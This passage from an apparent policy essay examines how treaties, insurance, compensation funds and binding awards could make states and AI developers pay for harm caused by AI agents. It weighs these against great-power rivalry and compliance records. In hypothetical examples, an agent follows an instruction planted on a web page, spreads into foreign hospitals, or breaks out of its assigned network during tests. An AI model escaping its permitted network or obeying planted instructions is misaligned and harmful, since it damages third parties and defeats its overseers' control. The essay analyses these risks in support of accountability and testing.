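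Trout would also cap what the developer owes. A company's assets already limit what it can lose, so a cap set well above them need not make it more careless, and compulsory insurance up to the cap would increase what victims can collect. Trout thinks a limit much above $200 billion would discourage companies from building models but would not make them more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that a cap would lower premiums, though it might also increase risk-taking. The argument for a cap depends on keeping insurance affordable, so it does not apply directly to a state. A treaty could cap the company's share and leave its government liable for the rest, as French law does for launches.

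Trout's scheme also uses compulsory insurance to make companies pay for danger in advance, because the company that wins a race is often the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers also inspect companies. American nuclear insurers send their own engineers into plants, and the operators' joint safety institute once got a utility's chief executive removed by sharing warnings that the company had ignored. Trout expects AI insurers to be similarly strict, because they would have to pool their money to cover such large risks and so would not compete by being lenient. This requires an insurance market, and Tran observes that many countries barely have one.

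Trout proposes that the government insure risks that no private insurer will take and charge developers a fee before each large training run. If experts estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a model would cause a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. A $30 million precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $50 million in fees. American reactor owners, by contrast, paid the government fees based on power output, which gave them no reason to run a plant more carefully.

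The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the experts predicted. Its score is log(*x*/*y*), where *x* is the share of experts who gave it and *y* is the average share they predicted, so an answer chosen by 30% when the experts expected 15% scores log 2. Experts earn the most by answering honestly if most of the others do too. Because a developer would want a low fee, the government could ignore that developer's answers when setting the developer's fee. The developer might then exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

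A treaty could oblige every party to run such a scheme. In the blackout, A's company would have paid a fee and B's start-up would not, so the company's fee would have to account for the risk of what strangers do with published weights. Trout also concedes that no government could pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's existence.

### A common fund

If a fund paid victims directly, D would not have to decide between A, B and C. Tran discusses the compensation schemes that the World Health Organization and its partners set up for people in poorer countries injured by COVID-19 vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove that a manufacturer was at fault, and the schemes reached places with weak courts or armed conflict. A small levy on each dose funded the main scheme.

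The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds are closer to what an AI treaty would need. When a tanker spills oil, the shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance. Beyond that limit, a fund pays, financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. An AI fund could charge companies that sell large amounts of computing power or run the biggest models. It would hold the money before any accident, so victims would not have to seize a foreign state's property to collect compensation.

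Tran reports that many scholars support no-fault compensation for AI harm, but far fewer want governments to underwrite it fully. Vaccines are a public good, whereas companies build AI mainly for profit. If taxpayers covered the losses while shareholders kept the profits, the companies would have less reason to be careful. This objection is much weaker where the government itself runs the system or sponsored its development.

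Another danger is that nobody pays into the fund. At the Barbados summit on AI safety in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres sought about $3 billion to help countries build AI capacity. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the hosts' declaration named no donors. A compensation fund that relied on voluntary gifts would probably fare worse, so the treaty should make the levy compulsory.

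### Military systems

The Space Liability Convention makes no exception for military satellites, and Canada was able to claim compensation over one. An AI treaty would likewise have to cover military AI to protect the Manchester hospital from a foreign cyber unit.

An AI liability treaty that covered every military agent could fail as a 1962 treaty on liability for nuclear-powered ships did. That treaty also covered warships, and it never came into force after the United States and the Soviet Union, which both had nuclear submarines, objected. Negotiators in Geneva have spent years on autonomous weapons alone, and Berliner Zeitung reports that governments have extended those talks only until 2028.

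A compromise would cover military systems in peacetime and exclude damage from fighting between the parties to an armed conflict. Neutral countries could still claim if an AI agent spread to their hospitals. States might accept this more easily under absolute liability, because they could pay without disclosing how the system worked. The claimant state would have to prove only whose agent it was and what damage it did.

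### Making the award binding

Copying the Space Liability Convention's non-binding awards would be unwise. Requiring every dispute to go to the International Court of Justice would be stronger, but it would drive away states that have refused the Court's general jurisdiction. One middle course is to make awards binding up to a fixed sum, say $500 million per accident, and treat any amount above it as a recommendation. Each government would then know the most a tribunal could order it to pay for any one accident.

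The nuclear conventions offer another route that needs no international court. Victims sue in the courts of one state, usually the one where the accident happened, and the other parties must recognise the judgment. A state sued under the conventions may not plead immunity from suit, but it keeps its immunity from execution, so it could lose and still not pay. An AI treaty should name the courts of the state where the harm occurred, because harm such as a blackout has a clear location even when the software that caused it does not.

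An AI treaty also needs a record-keeping article, which the Space Liability Convention lacks. The article should require developers and operators to keep records of what their systems did, and require the tribunal to presume that any records a state withholds would have counted against that state. Open-weight models would remain a problem, because anyone can run a copy without keeping a log.

### How far the comparison with space holds

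The comparison between satellites and AI is strongest in the position of the victims. People under a satellite's path and people on a grid run by an AI agent bear a risk that others chose, and they can do little to protect themselves. The 1972 Space Liability Convention is also an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to pay for damage on each other's soil because either could be the victim, and an American AI agent could cross into a Chinese network as easily as a Chinese agent could cross into an American one.

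States also license launches. They could license large AI developers too, but most do not. The Outer Space Treaty already required governments to authorise and supervise private space companies when those governments accepted liability for them. An AI treaty without a similar duty would make governments liable for harm caused by companies they do not control.

The space model doesn't suit AI because AI models are far more numerous than space launches and harder to track. The world makes about 300 orbital launches a year, which are visible on radar, and the 1975 Registration Convention requires states to register the objects they put into orbit. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, passed two million models in 2025. People can copy a model without telling anyone, and the original developer cannot recall the copies.

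AI harm can also have several mixed causes, which rarely happens in space. Canada had little trouble proving that Cosmos 954 was Soviet, but D's engineers might find an unlabelled, modified model running on borrowed servers and following an instruction from a web page. The space model therefore fits best where a known company or army runs a powerful system itself. A common fund would be better for cases where copies circulate freely, which the space model fits worst.

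The AI powers would also take on more financial risk under a treaty with unlimited liability than the superpowers did under the 1972 treaty. Governments in 1972 could expect most space debris to fall in the sea or on empty land, but no government can put a comparable limit on what an AI accident might cost.

### Where governments stood in 2026

Guterres has asked for much less than a liability treaty. In Barbados on 23 November, he called for a "principles-based multilateral framework", with independent oversight, within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He listed elements including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, but not compensation. In July he told delegates in Geneva that countries should also assign legal responsibility, according to UN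 India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit did not discuss military AI.

An interviewer asked Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados should be able to shut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She was talking about the laboratory, not the state that hosts it.

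The United States opposes global AI rules. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The same commentary describes China's position as the opposite and mentions a narrow US-China agreement on AI incidents. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either country had committed to Guterres's framework.

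Scholars have not drafted a treaty under which D could collect from A, B or C. Tran compares models but deliberately proposes no institution, and Trout's schemes would make companies pay, with governments as their insurers. Gawłowicz (2026), in *From Outer Space to Algorithms*, borrows directly from space law, including the idea of the state as "ultimate guarantor", but applies it to decisions that a government's own offices make with AI, which would help a citizen against her own tax office. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that states should answer for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons even when no individual acted deliberately, a narrower idea than a treaty on AI accidents.

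A smaller group of states could start without the United States and China. Global Issues reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models. President Macron of France told the summit that companies should have to accept a set of security principles before they can sell in a market. Under the oil pollution treaties, a large tanker must carry insurance to enter a member's port, even if the ship's own country never joined. Members of an AI treaty could likewise require proof of insurance from any company that sells AI services to their hospitals, banks or power grids. American and Chinese companies would have to comply or give up those customers. The rule would not cover foreign militaries or open-weight models that people run at home.

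## Whether liability would restrain states in an AI race

Making it easier for victims to collect would not necessarily make governments more careful. In Shavell's model, a judgment-proof company, meaning one that cannot pay for the harm it might cause, spends too little on preventing it. People sometimes say that states are judgment-proof too. They may mean that a state lacks the money, that the law protects it from having to pay, or that paying does not hurt the officials who make the decisions. The claim about money is the weakest, at least for the leading AI powers.

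### Whether a state could afford to pay

American officials who assess safety rules assign a dollar value to each death a rule would prevent. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million. At that rate, an AI disaster that killed a million people would cost $14.2 trillion. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) puts US government revenue in the year to September 2026 at $5.40 trillion, so the disaster would cost about 2.6 years of revenue.

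The United States could not pay $14.2 trillion at once, but it could probably borrow it. It already owes more than $40 trillion and spent $1.36 trillion servicing its debt that year, or about 3.4% of the debt. At the same rate, the new borrowing would cost about $480 billion a year, which is 9% of revenue. Lenders might well charge more, and the government would have to raise taxes or cut spending, but it would not be insolvent.

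Past awards and settlements have mostly valued lives at much less. The table applies four rates to a million deaths. The last rate overstates what Uganda paid per death, because it counts the whole award for harm to people as compensation for deaths.

| Rate per death | Cost of a million deaths | Equivalent in US federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million (US safety guidance) | $14.2 trillion | 2.6 years |
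| $10 million (Libya's maximum for Lockerbie) | $10 trillion | 1.9 years |
| $300,000 (US payment for a wage earner on Iran Air 655) | $300 billion | 20 days |
| $22,500 (Uganda's payment to Congo, at most) | $22.5 billion | A day and a half |

A small host state could run out of money much sooner. If a government with $10 billion of annual revenue used cheap electricity to attract an AI company, and the company's system did $50 billion of harm abroad, full compensation would take five years of revenue. Shavell's model would fit that government almost as well as it fits a company.

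### What a state can expect to pay

Legal protection does much more than poverty to shield a large state. An example with invented figures shows how much. Suppose that a military's AI agent does $50 billion of harm in other countries. The claimants have a 30% chance of proving that the state broke a rule, a 10% chance of finding a court with jurisdiction, and a 30% chance of collecting the award, which covers half the harm. The state's expected cost is:

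$50 billion × 30% × 10% × 30% × 50% = $225 million

That is less than half of one percent of the harm. A treaty modelled on the Space Liability Convention would change two of the figures. Claimants would only have to prove that the state's system caused the damage, so their claim might have an 80% chance of success, and they could always ask for a claims commission. The commission's award would still not bind the state, so the chance of collecting stays at 30%. The last column of the table adds binding awards and a waiver of immunity from seizure.

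| | Law today | Space-type treaty | Treaty with binding, enforceable awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants prove their case | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| A tribunal can hear it | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| They collect the award | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Share of harm covered | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected cost to the state | $225 million | $6 billion | $18 billion |

The chances are probably linked in practice, because a state that has accepted a court's jurisdiction is more likely to pay what the court orders. If such a state always paid, the expected cost under today's law would rise to $750 million, still only 1.5% of the harm.

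All these sums apply only if the accident happens, and before the release the government faces just a risk of it. Suppose a $50 million containment test would cut that risk from 3% to 1%. The test would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so it is clearly worth running. But under today's law it would save the government only $4.5 million in expected payments, and a government that cared only about its own costs would skip it. Under the space-type treaty the test would save $120 million, so the same government would run it.

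Suppose instead that the government could cut the risk by the same amount only by delaying the release for six months, which would give a rival a lead worth $5 billion. That is a modest value for a lead, since it is less than a tenth of 1% of one year's US federal revenue and leaves out any military advantage. Neither treaty in the table would make the government wait, because even if its victims were certain to collect every dollar, waiting would save it only $1 billion. On these figures, liability could make better testing worthwhile for the government, but not a six-month delay.

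### Whether payment hurts the people who decide

The example assumes that every dollar a state pays is a dollar lost to whoever makes the decision. Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, argued that this is a mistake because governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. He was writing about American constitutional law, which requires the government to compensate people whose property it takes. Taxpayers provide the money, and the officials who chose the policy keep their salaries. Those officials care about votes, so a payment deters them only if it loses them political support.

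A payment of $225 million, spread over about 150 million American taxpayers, comes to $1.50 each, which would change hardly anyone's vote. A state may also pay long after the decision that caused the harm, as Iraq did after invading Kuwait. Compensation might even make a harmful policy easier to continue, because victims who have been paid have less reason to campaign against it.

One argument that liability would restrain states is that officials have limited budgets, so money spent on damages cannot go to projects that win votes. Posner and Sykes (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law*, add that paying damages hurts officials more politically when the money goes to foreigners. They expect governments to take precautions that are "politically cost-effective", which may not be the ones an economist would choose. They also call it an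 "optimistic conjecture" that government departments will try to minimise their liability as companies do, because they knew of no empirical research on this.

Liability is less likely to restrain an agency if the damages come out of someone else's budget. Awards under the Federal Tort Claims Act mostly come from a central fund, so a federal laboratory whose AI agent shut down a hospital would normally pay nothing. Congress could change this by requiring agencies to repay the fund, as it did in 2002 for certain discrimination claims brought by federal employees.

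Some governments may worry too much about damages. Serkin (2006) argues that American local governments are risk-averse, so the prospect of a large award may stop them from doing useful things. A town that could lose a year's budget in one lawsuit has much more to fear than a government with revenue of $5.40 trillion, so his argument probably applies better to a small host state than to the United States or China.

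Levinson's argument is also weaker when the victims live abroad. Citizens harmed by their own government's policy can at least vote against it, but foreigners can't, so the government might ignore their losses entirely unless they can claim compensation. Such claims would be an improvement even if they put only slight political pressure on the government.

### When the state can control the wrongdoer

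Posner and Sykes compare a state with an employer. A delivery driver who injures someone may have no money, so courts let the victim sue the company, which then has a reason to train and supervise its drivers. Similarly, a soldier who harms foreigners may be poor, immune from suit or beyond the reach of foreign courts, and the government can easily supervise its soldiers.

The economic case for liability depends on that ability to supervise. Posner and Sykes give the example of a homeowner whose plumber floods the house next door. The homeowner doesn't know what precautions a plumber should take, and the plumber usually has a business with its own money. Making the homeowner liable would do little except add another party to the lawsuit.

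A state whose military runs an AI agent is in the employer's position, since it chooses the agent's task and can order tests before release. A state that only hosts a private developer is more like the homeowner, since it may not understand the system. But unlike a homeowner, it can hire experts and require the company to let them in. This supports making a host state liable if its companies could do more harm than they can pay for, particularly where the state has the staff to inspect them.

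In a note on employers, Posner and Sykes suggest that the best rule may sometimes be to hold an employer liable only if it failed to set and enforce a proper policy. Applied to states, this rule would resemble due diligence. It suits a host government, because a company's accident may happen despite good regulation, but it suits a military less well, because victims can seldom find out what policy the military had.

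Posner and Sykes are much less hopeful that liability would limit the scale of what governments do. A company that pays for the harm it causes must raise its prices, and it then sells less. Governments rarely charge for what they do, so liability doesn't reduce their activity in this way. Posner and Sykes expect wartime compensation to make armies train soldiers better, but not to change the decision to fight or the number of troops. The decision to race for better AI looks similar to the decision to fight. A government that believes its security depends on being first will treat damages as a minor expense, but it may still accept a rule that agents must run in a closed network before wider use.

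Posner and Sykes argue that an authoritarian government may be especially good at controlling its officials if its leaders want it to, but that if the leader orders the dangerous act, nobody in the country may be able to stop it. They see the same problem, to a lesser degree, with an American president who no longer cares about re-election.

Raising damages cannot make up for such low odds of payment. Posner and Sykes explain that if victims can trace a harm to the company that caused it only half the time, doubling the damages gives the company the right incentive. In the $50 billion example, a claim under today's law has a 0.9% chance of producing any payment. Offsetting those odds would take an award of about $5.6 trillion, slightly more than the US government's revenue in 2026. International courts award compensation for actual loss, so none would order such a sum.

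Posner and Sykes later argued in *Efficient Breach of International Law* that some violations of international law are economically desirable, so perfect deterrence would be undesirable. If a state can compensate everyone it harms and still be better off, breaking a trade commitment may leave nobody worse off. That reasoning is hard to apply to an AI accident that kills people, because no payment can bring them back, and on the figures above most victims would receive nothing.

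### What the compliance record shows

States usually carry out the final judgments of international courts. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* reviews four studies of the International Court of Justice, dated 2004 to 2012, all of which found non-compliance to be rare. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers 29 rulings by the Court and its predecessor on land, rivers and sea borders. States carried out 25 of them, carried out three more after an appeal, and failed to carry out one.

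But border rulings are a poor guide to claims for damages, because both governments often want a settled border and each may have agreed to go to court. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) reports international lawyer Yuval Shany's objection that compliance rates may mislead because states may bring only the cases that are easy to resolve. Compliance can also be hard to judge. *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (Paulson, 2004) cites the Court's registrar, who pointed out that what a state declares may differ from what it does, and that the effects of a judgment may appear only much later.

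More recent results are mixed. Among the Court's final judgments in roughly the decade to 2024, Webb counts five with full compliance, four with partial compliance and four with none. One of the five was Uganda's payment to Congo, although Uganda had paid only the first of five instalments at the time. Japan is among the failures, having started a new whaling programme in the Antarctic after the Court ruled against its existing one there in 2014. A government that a court had ordered to stop an AI project could similarly restart it under another name.

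By 2022 the International Court of Justice had set an amount of compensation in only four cases, against Albania, Congo, Nicaragua and Uganda. Nicaragua paid Costa Rica within five weeks. Albania settled the *Corfu Channel* award for $2 million, more than forty years after the Court made it. None of the four was a major power, so the cases are weak evidence of what the United States or China would do.

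The United States has obeyed the International Court of Justice selectively. In 1999 Arizona executed Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, although the Court had ordered the United States to do all it could to delay the execution until the case was over. In 2004 the Court ruled that the United States should review the cases of Mexican prisoners who had not been told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court held that he could not compel them, and Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, in 2008. By then the United States had left the agreement that let the International Court hear such cases. The federal government was responsible under international law for something it could not control at home, and Posner and Sykes expect liability to have the least effect in that situation.

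States comply with interim orders less often than with final judgments, but interim orders would matter most while a dangerous agent was still running. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, write that states largely ignored the Court's interim orders in the cases over Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Israel's war in Gaza. They add that the Security Council has never used its power to enforce a judgment.

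Garay and colleagues propose a way around the Council. They argue that every state has a legal interest in compliance with the Court's decisions, because the Court is one of the main alternatives to war. Any state could then take countermeasures against a government that refused to obey. Larger economies could act for a small country whose own countermeasures would hardly affect an AI power. But the argument is new, and governments disagree about whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. It also depends on other states being willing to accept the consequences of acting.

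### Why powerful states sometimes pay

The $225 million in the example counts only court-ordered payments. Governments have often paid without a judgment, and an AI power would have reasons to. If the injured country is an ally, its government can raise the matter whenever the AI power wants help with a military base or a vote at the UN. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AI power settles for a tenth of the $50 billion. Its expected payment is then $2 billion, almost nine times the figure for litigation. A country that the AI power does not need would have much less influence.

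Governments also fear retaliation. *Economic Foundations of International Law*, by Posner and Sykes, treats this fear as necessary for international law to work at all. It is a strong motive between the United States and China but a weak one when the victim is a country with no agents and little trade.

States pay very large sums when their own courts order them to. After the US Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs in 2026, the government refunded $145 billion within the fiscal year, according to BNN Bloomberg. That is nearly three times the harm in the example. Returning money collected unlawfully is easier to defend than compensating foreigners for an accident, but the refunds still suggest that the United States is judgment-proof mainly in relation to people who cannot use its courts. Congress could let foreign victims of American AI sue in those courts, which would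 do more for them than any award from The Hague.

Liability can also work indirectly, by influencing the rules a government sets for companies. A state facing a $6 billion expected cost for an AI accident would have a reason to require licences and insurance from developers, as governments already do for rocket launches. This could happen even if officials felt no remorse and voters didn't notice the payment, as long as the finance ministry wanted to pass on the cost.

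### Liability between rivals

Competition changes these calculations because each government's best choice depends on the other's. Suppose two rival governments are each deciding whether to delay releasing an AI system for six months of tests. A government that delays alone loses a lead worth $5 billion, but if both delay, neither loses anything. Each untested release adds $1 billion in expected harm to other countries.

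If neither government is liable, a joint delay saves them nothing, and they have little reason to negotiate one. If both are fully liable, a joint delay saves each of them $1 billion, which gives them a reason to agree on one. But each can still gain $5 billion by breaking the agreement, so each needs a way to check that the other is complying.

Liability would work badly if it applied to only one side. The liable government would still go ahead, because the $1 billion in liability is less than the $5 billion at stake, and it would pay for accidents while its rival did not. If the liability were heavy enough to make it wait, it would lose the lead. Its officials would therefore probably refuse to sign the treaty unless the rival did. Liability can also be one-sided under a treaty that both have signed. More evidence will come out of a country with a free press and independent courts than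 one without them, so claimants will find it easier to prove cases against it.

A government that hides an accident avoids both the payment and the embarrassment, so higher liability makes hiding more attractive. It may also discourage testing. Posner and Sykes mention a similar worry about employers, whose supervision may leave records that a claimant can use against them. If a military's tests showed that its agent broke out of its assigned network in 3% of runs, the results would be evidence of the military's carelessness. Absolute liability removes this deterrent to testing, because the state owes the same amount whatever it knew, but the state would still have a reason to hide that the agent was its own.

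A treaty would also have holdouts. Companies could move to a country that had not joined, and that country might welcome them for the tax revenue. An insurance requirement for companies selling in member states would limit this, but it would not restrain a holdout's military.

### Conditions set in advance

States may refuse to pay after an accident, and governments could reduce that problem by setting the money aside beforehand. Suppose that each member of a treaty deposited a **bond** of $10 billion with a neutral institution, which would pay victims directly once a commission found that the state's system had caused the harm. With an 80% chance of proof, the expected cost to the state would be $8 billion, compared with $6 billion under the space-type treaty in the table, even though that treaty's awards covered $25 billion. The bond would therefore give the state more reason to take care,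 despite being the smaller sum, because the state could not refuse to pay it.

Posting a bond would cost a state little unless an accident happened, since the state could keep the interest. But governments that have watched Western countries freeze Russia's reserves would be wary of leaving money where others could control it. The leading AI powers are the least likely to agree to post a bond, because nobody can force them.

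Compulsory insurance suits companies better than states. A developer pays the premium before release, while the managers who chose the release date are still in charge. That partly answers Levinson's point about timing, and it makes a dangerous system more expensive to run from the start. Compulsory insurance works only if insurers can estimate the risk, and they have few past accidents to go on. It also leaves out military systems, the kind a race between states is most likely to produce.

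In the six-month example, inspection can do what payment cannot, because it directly reduces the chance of an accident and lets each rival see whether the other is really waiting. Rivals have accepted inspection before. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 on-site inspections a year each, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after relations had collapsed over Ukraine. Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting missiles, which are large and countable. An inspector who can examine a model closely might also be able to steal it, and a government could run another copy elsewhere. Inspectors could more easily count the chips in a large data centre or watch an agreed test than verify that no other system existed.

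Some conditions need no foreign agreement. Posner and Sykes point out that even when liability does not deter a leader, it can encourage a democracy to limit the leader's powers beforehand, for instance by requiring the legislature's approval. Congress could forbid any agency to release an autonomous agent onto outside networks until an independent laboratory had tested it, and the rule would apply whether or not the president cared about damages. It would also help American victims get past the exception for policy choices. Classified programmes would be the hardest to cover, because the legislators and judges enforcing the rule might not know that the agent existed.
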